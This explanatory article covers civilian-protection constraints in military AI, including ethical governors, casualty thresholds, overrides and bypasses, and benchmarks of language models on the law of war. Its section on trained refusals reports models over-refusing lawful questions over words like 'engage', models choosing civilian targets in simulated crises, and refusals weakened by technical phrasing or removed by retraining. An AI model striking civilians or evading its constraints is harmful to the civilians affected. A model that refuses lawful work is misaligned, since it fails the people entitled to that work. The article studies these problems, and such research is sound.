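# Hardcoded civilian-protection constraints in military AI and the override of them

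## What is a hardcoded civilian-protection constraint?

A protective constraint is a rule built into a military system that blocks or limits an action in order to spare civilians. It is hardcoded when the system's design fixes it, so that operators cannot change it through the ordinary settings. A lorry's speed limiter is similar, because the driver can steer anywhere but has no switch for exceeding the limit. A more ambitious version would also prevent a commander's orders or later software updates from changing the rule.

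In a hypothetical strike, a brigade uses software that searches drone video and other intelligence for targets. The software finds a rocket launcher in the courtyard of an apartment block and proposes it to the brigade commander, along with a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian harm a strike would cause. The estimate is fourteen civilian deaths. The software contains a limit of ten, so it blocks the strike by refusing to pass the launcher's coordinates to any weapon, though the launcher stays on the map. The commander wants to proceed because the launcher fired on a nearby town an hour ago and she expects it to fire again within twenty minutes. A patrol has also told her that the residents left that morning, which the software has no record of. She may be right, but the patrol may have looked at the wrong building.

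### Where a constraint can act

The brigade's software is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or proposes targets for humans to decide on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn from data to recognise vehicles in video or pick useful signals out of intercepted calls. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives Israel's Lavender and Gospel as examples of software that classifies people or objects. It also describes reports that American forces in Iran used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

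An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains how in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensors take readings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it applies force when these match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. This mechanism does not require AI, and mines and some guns that defend ships against missiles already use it.

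Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and the same goes for remedies. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) lists four stages of targeting: target development, validation, engagement and post-strike assessment. In a decision-support system, a constraint can keep a candidate off the target list during development. At validation, it can stop the system from marking the target as approved or sending its coordinates onward. The software may no longer be involved at engagement, since a pilot who has written down the coordinates can attack without it.

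An autonomous weapon carries out every step between activation and impact itself, so a constraint can act at more points. It can prevent activation in the wrong area, reject a target that the sensors have picked out, or withhold fire at the last moment. Suppose the brigade had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever matches its target profile, to hunt for launchers. The limit of ten would then be built into the drone, and the commander might never learn that the drone had found the launcher and held fire. Because the user cannot choose the particular strike, the ICRC reads the law as requiring commanders to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. They can do that only if tight limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

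### The rules of war behind the constraints

The law that these constraints serve is mostly in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

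Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no numerical limit. An attack expected to kill fourteen civilians might be lawful if the launcher is about to hit a crowded town, but even one expected death would be excessive if the launcher is a burnt-out wreck.

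Article 57 sets out the duty to take precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the brigade commander, this could mean sending a drone over the apartment block to check the patrol's report, or picking a smaller warhead that brings the estimate below ten. She has to do only what is feasible, which gives her some leeway because she has just twenty minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army should not be able to plead lack of time when its own choice of an AI-enabled method has shortened the time for checking. Training material from Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes that the ICRC's study of customary law also includes the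 duty of precautions. Customary law binds states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

All these duties fall on people, so whether the constraint blocks a strike does not determine whether the strike is lawful or whether the commander should have called it off.

Armies add their own instructions on top of the law. Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces about when, where and against whom they may use force. They are often stricter than the law requires, and they can change from month to month during a campaign. A no-strike list names specific places that forces may not attack, typically hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and camps for displaced people. The list is more useful to a software designer because it turns a general prohibition into map coordinates that a program can check. But it protects only the places someone has entered, so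 staff must keep it current. They may also have to remove an entry, for example when a building loses its legal protection because the enemy fights from it. Even if the check against the list is hardcoded, people can still change what it catches by editing the list.

### Four kinds of constraint

The simplest constraints restrict targets by class, either by listing what a system may never attack or by listing the only things it may attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, proposes one of each. It would ban autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, and it would limit the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The reason for the second limit is that other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries soldiers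 in the morning may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon finds it, whereas a tank remains a military objective. Such constraints appeal to designers because the machine only has to recognise an object, without weighing other considerations.

A class ban without exceptions is usually stricter than the law. Article 56 of the Protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. But a dam loses this protection if the enemy puts it to a use beyond its ordinary purpose that helps military operations directly, regularly and to a significant degree, and if an attack is the only feasible way to end that help. A designer who hardcodes "never attack a dam" gives up that exception.

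Limits on place and time are even simpler for a machine to apply, because it needs only its position and a clock. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out, and a human supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The draft shows what negotiators were discussing, not what they accepted. The group's chair reported, in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September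 2026. Austria complained at the same meeting that this version had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

Another kind of constraint makes the system refuse when it is unsure. Its legal model is articles 50 and 52 of the Protocol, which presume, when there is doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is a civilian building. In software, the rule might block a strike if the confidence of the identification is under 95 percent. Whether that protects anyone depends on how closely the stated confidence matches the real error rate. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), in the law and policy journal Just Security. A refusal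 rule would have helped in the snow only if the software's confidence had fallen along with its accuracy.

The limit of ten in the brigade's software is a casualty threshold, a number of expected civilian deaths above which the system blocks a strike or sends it to a higher authority. The rule of proportionality contains no number, so the threshold is a separate, cruder limit that an army sets alongside it. Assaad and Dorsey write that safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation are rarely part of a system's architecture, and that building them in is arguably impossible. Their doubt applies most strongly to a machine that weighs deaths against military advantage. Comparing an estimate with ten is trivial, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate, and the dispute in the example is entirely about whether anyone is still in the building.

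The same launcher can satisfy one kind of constraint and fail another. It passes a class test because a rocket launcher is military by nature. It would fail a limit of place if the town lay outside the permitted area, and a tarpaulin over it might lower the system's confidence below the required threshold. An ethical governor is one design for enforcing such rules. It is a software component that checks each proposed use of force against them before weapon release.

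### Overrides, updates and bypasses

People use the word "override" for two opposite acts. In a negative override, a human stops an action that the system would have taken, as when an operator calls off a drone that has begun its dive. People need this power because Article 57 requires them to cancel attacks that turn out to be unlawful, and the UN draft accordingly asks that states be able to deactivate autonomous weapons in time. Hardcoding a protective constraint doesn't limit this power. In a positive override, a human makes the system take an action that its constraints have blocked. The brigade commander wants a positive override that would let her enter a code to make the software release the coordinates, despite the fourteen deaths expected in the apartment block. A statement that "a human can always override the system" may describe either power.

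Updating the constraint differs from overriding it. If a technician installs a new version in which the limit is thirty, the launcher no longer triggers a block, nor does any later target with an estimate of up to thirty. An override applies to one strike, for which one commander can answer, while an update applies to every strike from then on, and the commander may not know about it. The UN draft would require a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It would also require states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in the field, without human intervention. Neither provision quite covers using a system for a new purpose without changing its code. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool through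 its operators' experiments. Constraints that suited the old use can stay in place but fail to address the dangers of the new one.

Bypass means achieving the blocked result another way. For example, the commander reads the launcher's position off the map and telephones an artillery battery whose guns have no such constraint. The software has worked as designed, but the shells still land in the courtyard. Bypass is easiest with decision-support systems because they provide information that a person can use elsewhere. To bypass the constraint on an autonomous weapon, the commander needs a second weapon within reach.

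"Non-overridable" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which person or body cannot set the constraint aside. A lorry driver, for example, cannot get past the speed limiter, but a garage with the right equipment can reset it. In the brigade, the operator at the screen may be unable to override the limit of ten while the commander holds a release code. The commander may also lack the code, and a general at headquarters may hold it instead. Even if no one in the chain of command can lift the limit, the supplier can still write a version without it, and the state can order the supplier to do so or hire another supplier.

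In a US bill, too, whether a constraint can be overridden depends on who is trying to override it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Just Security reports that the Secretary of Defense could waive the prohibition in extraordinary circumstances, provided the weapon's error rate is no higher than a human operator's, but a brigade commander could not. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill kept the prohibition and removed the waiver, which leaves the power to lift the prohibition with Congress.

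### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Targeting software came into heavy use in 2026 while the limits on it were still in dispute. Just Security cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, ten times what its forces could process before Maven. In the same months, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over safeguards in a contract, and a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. No one has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Most of the bills that followed in the US Senate concentrate on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, so their prohibitions don't cover much of the software that develops targets. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the September text. Jurist's *UN arms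 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia kept the November review conference from agreeing on a mandate to turn the text into a treaty.

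## How would a system check a strike against its constraints?

Before the brigade's software blocks the strike on the rocket launcher, some component has to compare the strike with the rules. The best-known design is the ethical governor. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype with two colleagues in 2009, with US Army funding. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within set bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out, so every lethal action has to pass through it.

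### The ethical governor

The formal description begins with a situation, S, and the set P of all the responses open to the machine in that situation, such as flying on, circling, or dropping a particular bomb from a particular point. The control software proposes one of them, ρ. Some responses in P are lethal, and some of the lethal ones would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Call this forbidden group U. The governor has to ensure that

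ρ ∉ U

which means that no response from U ever reaches the controls. When the control software proposes one, the governor maps it to the null response, ρ → ∅, and nothing fires. It also notifies the operator and the planning software, naming the constraint responsible, so that they can look for another way.

The governor uses a constraint set, C, to work out whether ρ is acceptable, because no one could write out U in advance for every situation. Each constraint is a statement that a program can evaluate as true or false, with an explanation in words for the operator and a switch that makes it active or inactive. Some constraints are prohibitions (F), such as one in the prototype that was true whenever a target the system had identified was near a cultural landmark. Others are obligations (O), such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The laws of war stay in a long-term store, which only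 two people acting together can change, while the rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term store.

The sensors supply a class for each possible target, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. Staff set a threshold of certainty, τ, before the mission. A lethal response then passes only if

λ ≥ τ, and every active constraint in F is false, and at least one active constraint in O is true.

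After that, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares this harm with the limit in a table for the target's military importance, ranked from 1 to 5. In the prototype's table, importance 1 justified no collateral damage, 2 a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration.

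Suppose the brigade's software had such a governor, and the proposed response ρ was to send the launcher's coordinates to a battery with large warheads. The software is 97 percent certain that the object is a rocket launcher, which exceeds the threshold τ of 95 percent, so the identification passes. The launcher is inside the permitted area and no hospital is within range of the blast, so neither of those prohibitions applies. But F also prohibits strikes expected to kill more than ten civilians. The estimate is fourteen, so the governor blocks the strike (ρ → ∅) and notifies the commander that the limit of ten was the reason.

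The planning software now tries a smaller warhead, which lowers the estimate to eight deaths. The strike no longer violates any prohibition, but the governor also requires an obligation to carry it out. If the brigade's orders require forces to engage launchers that have fired on the town, the governor moves on to the table. If the orders contain no such requirement, it blocks the strike again. The table is the last step, and the governor blocks the strike there if the launcher has an importance of only 2 and the table counts eight deaths as medium damage.

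The patrol's report that the residents have left could change the result, because the design accepts outside intelligence as evidence. Once someone enters "building empty", the estimate of civilian harm falls and the same logic permits the large warhead. The governor cannot check whether the patrol looked at the wrong building.

Arkin's test for an obligation is unusual because the laws of war mostly forbid or permit attacks, and a soldier who may lawfully shoot can usually choose not to. Where no order applies, the test makes the machine more restrained than the law, since permission alone is not enough. But when an order applies and nothing prohibits the attack, the design has no further step for showing mercy or reconsidering. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, treat the choice not to shoot as a separate issue from whether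 such weapons can obey the law. Arkin returned to this choice in later work, using the example of child soldiers, whom it may be legal to shoot when they attack but whom a soldier might try to deal with in some other way.

### What the 2009 simulation tested

The prototype controlled only a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Arkin's team had set the control software to propose attacking any enemy it identified, so it proposed attacking the soldiers. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

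The other scenario put an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and an order required the drone to attack it. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building. It selected one that spared both but could have killed the people in the taxi. The rules allowed this because the importance of the target justified limited harm.

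The logic worked in the cases its designers chose, but the simulator supplied the governor with the facts, including that the people in the cemetery were enemy soldiers, that the place was a cemetery, and where the hospital stood. The designers also entered the importance of the convoy and invented the blast radii of the weapons. They acknowledged that accurate identification in the confusion of war was a major assumption of the research, and said they believed it would eventually be possible.

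*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, later work for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, returns to the convoy scenario. It proposes running many variations of such scenarios and giving each weapon a score for its readiness. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the minimum of legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. The paper says the structure that would link test evidence to scores is under development, and it reports no test results. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), proposes a newer check related to the governor. Software would evaluate a machine-readable legal document, which could be a military mission plan, each time an AI agent acts. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

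### Minimally just AI

A weapon could also carry a much smaller set of rules. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's approach "maximally just" because it involves reasoning about everything that the law and the rules of engagement permit. They doubt that this can work reliably, and propose "minimally just" AI instead. People choose the target as usual, and the weapon's only role is to abort if it recognises something protected where it is about to strike. Their list includes the red cross and similar symbols, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. They want these constraints hardcoded, whereas Arkin's are entries in a database with an on-off switch.

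In the brigade's case, such a weapon would hit the launcher. An apartment block displays no protective symbol, and the weapon does not estimate deaths, so it would not abort even with fourteen people inside. If a Red Crescent ambulance drove into the courtyard after launch, however, the missile would turn away. If the commander had seen the ambulance and ordered the strike anyway, the missile would not turn away, because the design reacts only to protected things that the attack's planners did not expect.

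The minimal design's errors are also less serious than the governor's. If it mistakes a painted sign for a red cross, the attacker loses a shot. If it misses a real red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have with an ordinary missile. A governor that controls an autonomous weapon can make a worse mistake by clearing an attack that no human ordered. The minimal design's advantage shrinks if targeting staff start to rely on the missile and check less carefully themselves.

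An enemy could abuse the system by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that staff could check suspicious markings with the Red Cross. They also consider markings designed to fool image-recognition software. In one experiment, stickers that looked like wear and tear made a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs every time, though another team found that standard detectors still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz propose publishing the code and the training images so that many people can look for such weaknesses. This would also help an enemy, but they think it would make the systems more secure.

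Arkin's governor has to perceive much more than the minimal design. It must identify the target, locate it relative to boundaries and protected sites, predict the harm from each weapon, and receive a ranking of the target's importance. The minimal design has to recognise only a short list of objects and gestures, and needs information about which ones the planners already expected. Many of the objects are meant to be easy to recognise, such as a red cross painted on a hospital roof for pilots to see.

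### Language models trained to refuse

A developer can also train a constraint into a language model, which produces text in response to written instructions. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline until it tends to decline similar ones. The constraint is then in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so no line of code specifically forbids attacking hospitals. Further training can remove these refusals.

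Such models are already used in targeting. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven. That work led to strikes on 2,000 targets over 96 hours of the Iran war.

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model for something illegal and count refusals. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for violations of the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. Most refused more than 90 percent, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98 percent. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls the refusals fragile, because people who misuse a model seldom announce what they are doing. Mavi and colleagues also found weaknesses when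 prompts used technical language or asked for computer code.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could state the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 percent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. One question describes an important target whose destruction will probably kill fifteen civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether fifteen deaths would be excessive.

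The researchers also counted refusals as errors, since every question had a lawful answer. Refusals were rare, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model declined some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". A filter that reacts to vocabulary protects civilians poorly, because lawful and unlawful orders use the same words.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which the model has to make a plan. Its 136 scenarios are adapted from real conflicts since 1945 and include complications such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The study ran nine models in January and February 2026 and measured how often they recommended a lawful action. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three large open-weight models scored between 76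 and 82 percent. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 percent, and they often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

The small models' poor results matter because a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on its onboard computer. Engineers often compress models to fit such hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent.

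Refusals in this test had little to do with lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent, yet Claude's plans were lawful more often. The commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. The scores warrant some caution because language models assigned them, using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three of these judges were among the nine models tested.

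Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied how models act over a series of decisions. In each simulation, six copies of one model each governed an imaginary country in a fourteen-turn crisis. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of thirty. The list ran from diplomacy to air strikes and included five military targets, five with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian ones, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 thirty times each, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

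All three models attacked civilian targets, at least once in 67 percent of LLaMA's simulations, about a third of GPT-4o's and 17 percent of Gemini's. These strikes were a small share of each simulation's actions, which numbered up to 252. LLaMA averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. Each civilian or dual-use target had an assigned death toll, based on three historical attacks, and the average toll of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

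Drinkall warns that these figures compare models with each other and do not predict behaviour in a real war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. The models are also old now. Still, across three of these tests, GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent of openly illegal requests and answered 95 percent of the questions about the rules correctly, but chose a civilian target in about a third of its simulated crises. Nobody had asked it to commit a war crime in those simulations, though civilian targets were among the options.

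A governor with a single rule, "reject any action on a civilian target", would have prevented all of these strikes, because the menu labelled the targets. So a language model might propose actions while a simple program checks them, and the check would not depend on what the model had learned to refuse. Outside a simulation, though, something has to label the targets before the program can apply the rule.

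### Which constraints can a machine check?

Constraints differ in how much the system must infer and in whether anyone could later confirm that it was right. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to check.

| Question | What the machine needs | How someone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where am I, and what time is it? | A position fix and a clock | Compare with another instrument |
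| Is the target on the no-strike list? | The list and the target's coordinates | Look it up |
| Is that object a tank, or a red cross? | A sensor image and recognition software | Inspect the object, or test the software on labelled images |
| Is this person a civilian, or surrendering? | Behaviour and context as well as appearance | Investigate afterwards, often without a clear answer |
| How many civilians will the strike kill? | Who is present, and what the weapon will do | Count the dead, if anyone can reach the site |
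| Is that harm excessive? | All of the above, and the value of the target | No measurement can settle it |

Even simple checks can fail. An enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, and a lookup in an outdated no-strike list can work as designed but return the wrong answer. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting on the school in Minab indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, although the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation.

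The last question differs from the others because better sensors would not resolve it. Two experienced officers with identical facts may disagree about whether eight deaths are excessive for one launcher. In *WARBENCH*, disproportionate force made up the largest share of violations, at 38 percent, which fits the ranking. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent. These shares also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, and Li and colleagues could score proportionality only after lawyers converted it into a checklist.

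Designers can often replace a hard question with an easier one. A weapon that works only in a stretch of open sea just has to determine its position, because someone has already judged that no civilians will be there. The brigade's limit of ten replaces the question of whether the harm is excessive with an estimate of deaths that can be compared with the limit. In both cases, a person made the hard judgement earlier, with less information about the particular strike, and it may no longer hold when the weapon arrives. But other people can examine that judgement before anyone fires.

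### How well do machines recognise targets?

The middle of the table depends on recognition software, and there is little public evidence about military versions, most of it old. Maven's first algorithm labeled video from small reconnaissance drones in the Middle East. After a week it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software scanned satellite images and picked out a disused tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system passed the target to a rocket launcher.

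In early tests on tanks, Maven did worse than human analysts, and it did worst in snow. Bloomberg had reported on those tests by early 2024, so they don't show how well the current system performs. The drop in snow is more informative than the overall score, because the same problem turned up elsewhere. Models learn from the images they are given, and wars keep producing scenes that those images don't include. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, describes models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the software also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

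The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, concludes that algorithms can search more than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. When software searches many objects and few of them are targets, most of its alerts can be wrong even if its overall accuracy is high. For example, software might search 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers, and find 90 of the launchers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other vehicles, or 99. It would have classified 98.9 percent of the vehicles correctly, but 99 of its 189 alerts, more than half, would be false.

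Raising the threshold τ would reduce the false alarms, but the system would miss more launchers. For a constraint that protects civilians, this is usually better, because the machine holds fire when the identification is uncertain. For a minimal design that looks for red crosses, a lower threshold is usually better, because at a high one the missile fails to recognize a faded or half-hidden cross and hits the ambulance. The same recognition software would therefore need different settings for finding targets and for sparing people, and an accuracy figure is useful to a designer only if it separates false alarms from misses.

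### Can machines make the distinctions the law requires?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, opposed Arkin's project from the start. He thought sensors might be able to detect a human being but could not reliably identify a combatant. He also argued that a programmer could not translate "civilian" into code, because the law defines civilians as people who are not combatants and leaves the rest to common sense. Suppose a man runs across the courtyard towards the launcher with something long under his arm. He may be one of its crew or a resident trying to save a carpet. A soldier would consider the man's age, where he came from and what he did a minute ago, and Sharkey saw no prospect of a machine that could do this.

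*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* calls this the objection from unreliability, and notes that the law also distinguishes between combatants. An enemy soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, even though his uniform and face have not changed.

Arkin replied that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes shoot because they are frightened or want revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for more certainty or let the other side fire first. He needed to show only that a machine could do better than people, not that it would be perfect. For that, he relied on his 2009 assumption that identification would become good enough.

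Another reply is that many weapons do not face Sharkey's problem. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the legal principle, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies develop and use them. This is persuasive for a missile that hunts warships in open water, where it never has to classify a man with a carpet. It is much less persuasive for a loitering munition over a town, and it depends on armies continuing to keep such weapons away from civilians.

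Later evidence has weakened one part of Sharkey's objection more than the other. In 2009 it was reasonable to say that no program had common sense about a scene. By early 2026, the best model in *WARBENCH* correctly named 90 percent of the legal constraints that applied to complicated situations. But it worked from descriptions that someone else had written. The text identified the hospital for it, much as Arkin's simulator identified the cemetery for the governor. When Li and colleagues removed information from the descriptions, performance fell sharply. A model that reasons well still needs an accurate description of the scene, and the evidence from snow and jungle concerns the step of producing one.

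Some objections do not depend on accuracy. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, opposes handing the decision to kill to a machine. It draws on Pope Leo XIV's warning that delegating the use of force to machines undermines any basis on which a war could be just. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore apply even to a machine that never mistook a carpet for a rifle. The objection is weaker against a constraint that can only withhold fire, such as one that makes a missile abort over an ambulance, because it does not select anyone to be killed.

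Arkin's comparison with human soldiers can be tested, but little of the public evidence does so. The early Maven figures did compare machine and human, and the human analysts did better. Drinkall says a comparison with humans still needs to be done. In the US Senate, Slotkin's bill makes its waiver depend on such a comparison, and a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. For the man in the courtyard, testers would have to decide in advance which answer was right and how often a soldier would have got it wrong.

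## How have militaries used casualty thresholds?

Armies have already used numerical limits like the brigade's ten. The best-documented example is the American non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for US forces, defines it as a threshold for the casualties expected from a strike. Above that number, the command running the campaign had to send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement gave the decision to someone lower in the chain of command.

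The value therefore determined who could approve a strike, and an attack above it could still go ahead. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes a former senior military lawyer who calls it "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". The brigade commander facing fourteen expected deaths would telephone a general, and she could strike if he agreed. Staying under the value did not make a strike lawful, because the commander still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive for that target.

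The instruction lists five questions that staff must answer before any attack. Have they identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Could another weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties will there be? Is that harm excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide? Analysts reach the fourth question only when smaller warheads, delayed fuzes and similar measures still leave civilians in the danger area, so the cut-off value applied only to those strikes. The instruction's definition of a casualty also includes the injured, although officials and reporters usually describe the value as a number of deaths.

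### How the number began and how it moved

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the value to the first day of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001, when he headed the cell operating Predator drones. He told the trade publication Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four people around him. Gersten's team took them for bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region, replied that nobody could prove this and forbade the strike. Omar drove away, and the drone lost him.

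Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the number was six and there were four people near the target, a general could attack and the lawyers would have to stand down. By this account, the number began as a way to allow strikes. But Gersten also describes it as guidance from the president and senior commanders on how much civilian harm they would tolerate, which can also restrict a general.

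The military worked out each value in secret, and the president and the Secretary of Defense approved it before it went into the rules of engagement. The US never had a single value, since special forces and ordinary air forces could have different ones in the same country, as could two targets on the same day. Gersten recalls a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The figures in the table are therefore general settings that journalists learned about mostly from leaks and anonymous officials. The last row draws partly on Forces News' *US Civilian Casualties*, which relays the accounts of six unnamed Pentagon officials.

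| Campaign | Reported value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily; WikiLeaks documents cited by BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, later in the war | 6 | BuzzFeed News, which gives it as "reportedly" |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, against ISIS, at first | 0 | A declassified Pentagon report on one strike |
| Iraq and Syria, against ISIS, by 2016 | 5 in Iraq, up to 10 in some areas | Press reports and anonymous officials |

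The low value in Afghanistan reflected American worries about a backlash. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) connects the higher values against ISIS to a change of strategy in October 2015, a plan to retake the Iraqi city of Ramadi, mount more raids and put pressure on Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital. Defense Daily reports that the value stayed at zero for most targets until the end of 2016. The two accounts are compatible if exceptions became more common while the default stayed at zero.

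Commanders could also loosen a casualty threshold without changing the number, by letting a more junior officer approve strikes above it. At first, the head of Central Command had to decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike on ISIS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition later let the commander of the task force in the region, or his deputy, make that decision.

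Even a threshold of zero limited only the civilian deaths that staff expected. In March 2015, while that threshold was in force, an American strike on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra in Iraq probably killed four civilians, one of them a child.

### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman later told Defense Daily that the military had not found such values "either effective or useful". The basis for this judgement is unclear, because the spokesman also said it was generally impractical to compile statistics on whether a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were practical and necessary.

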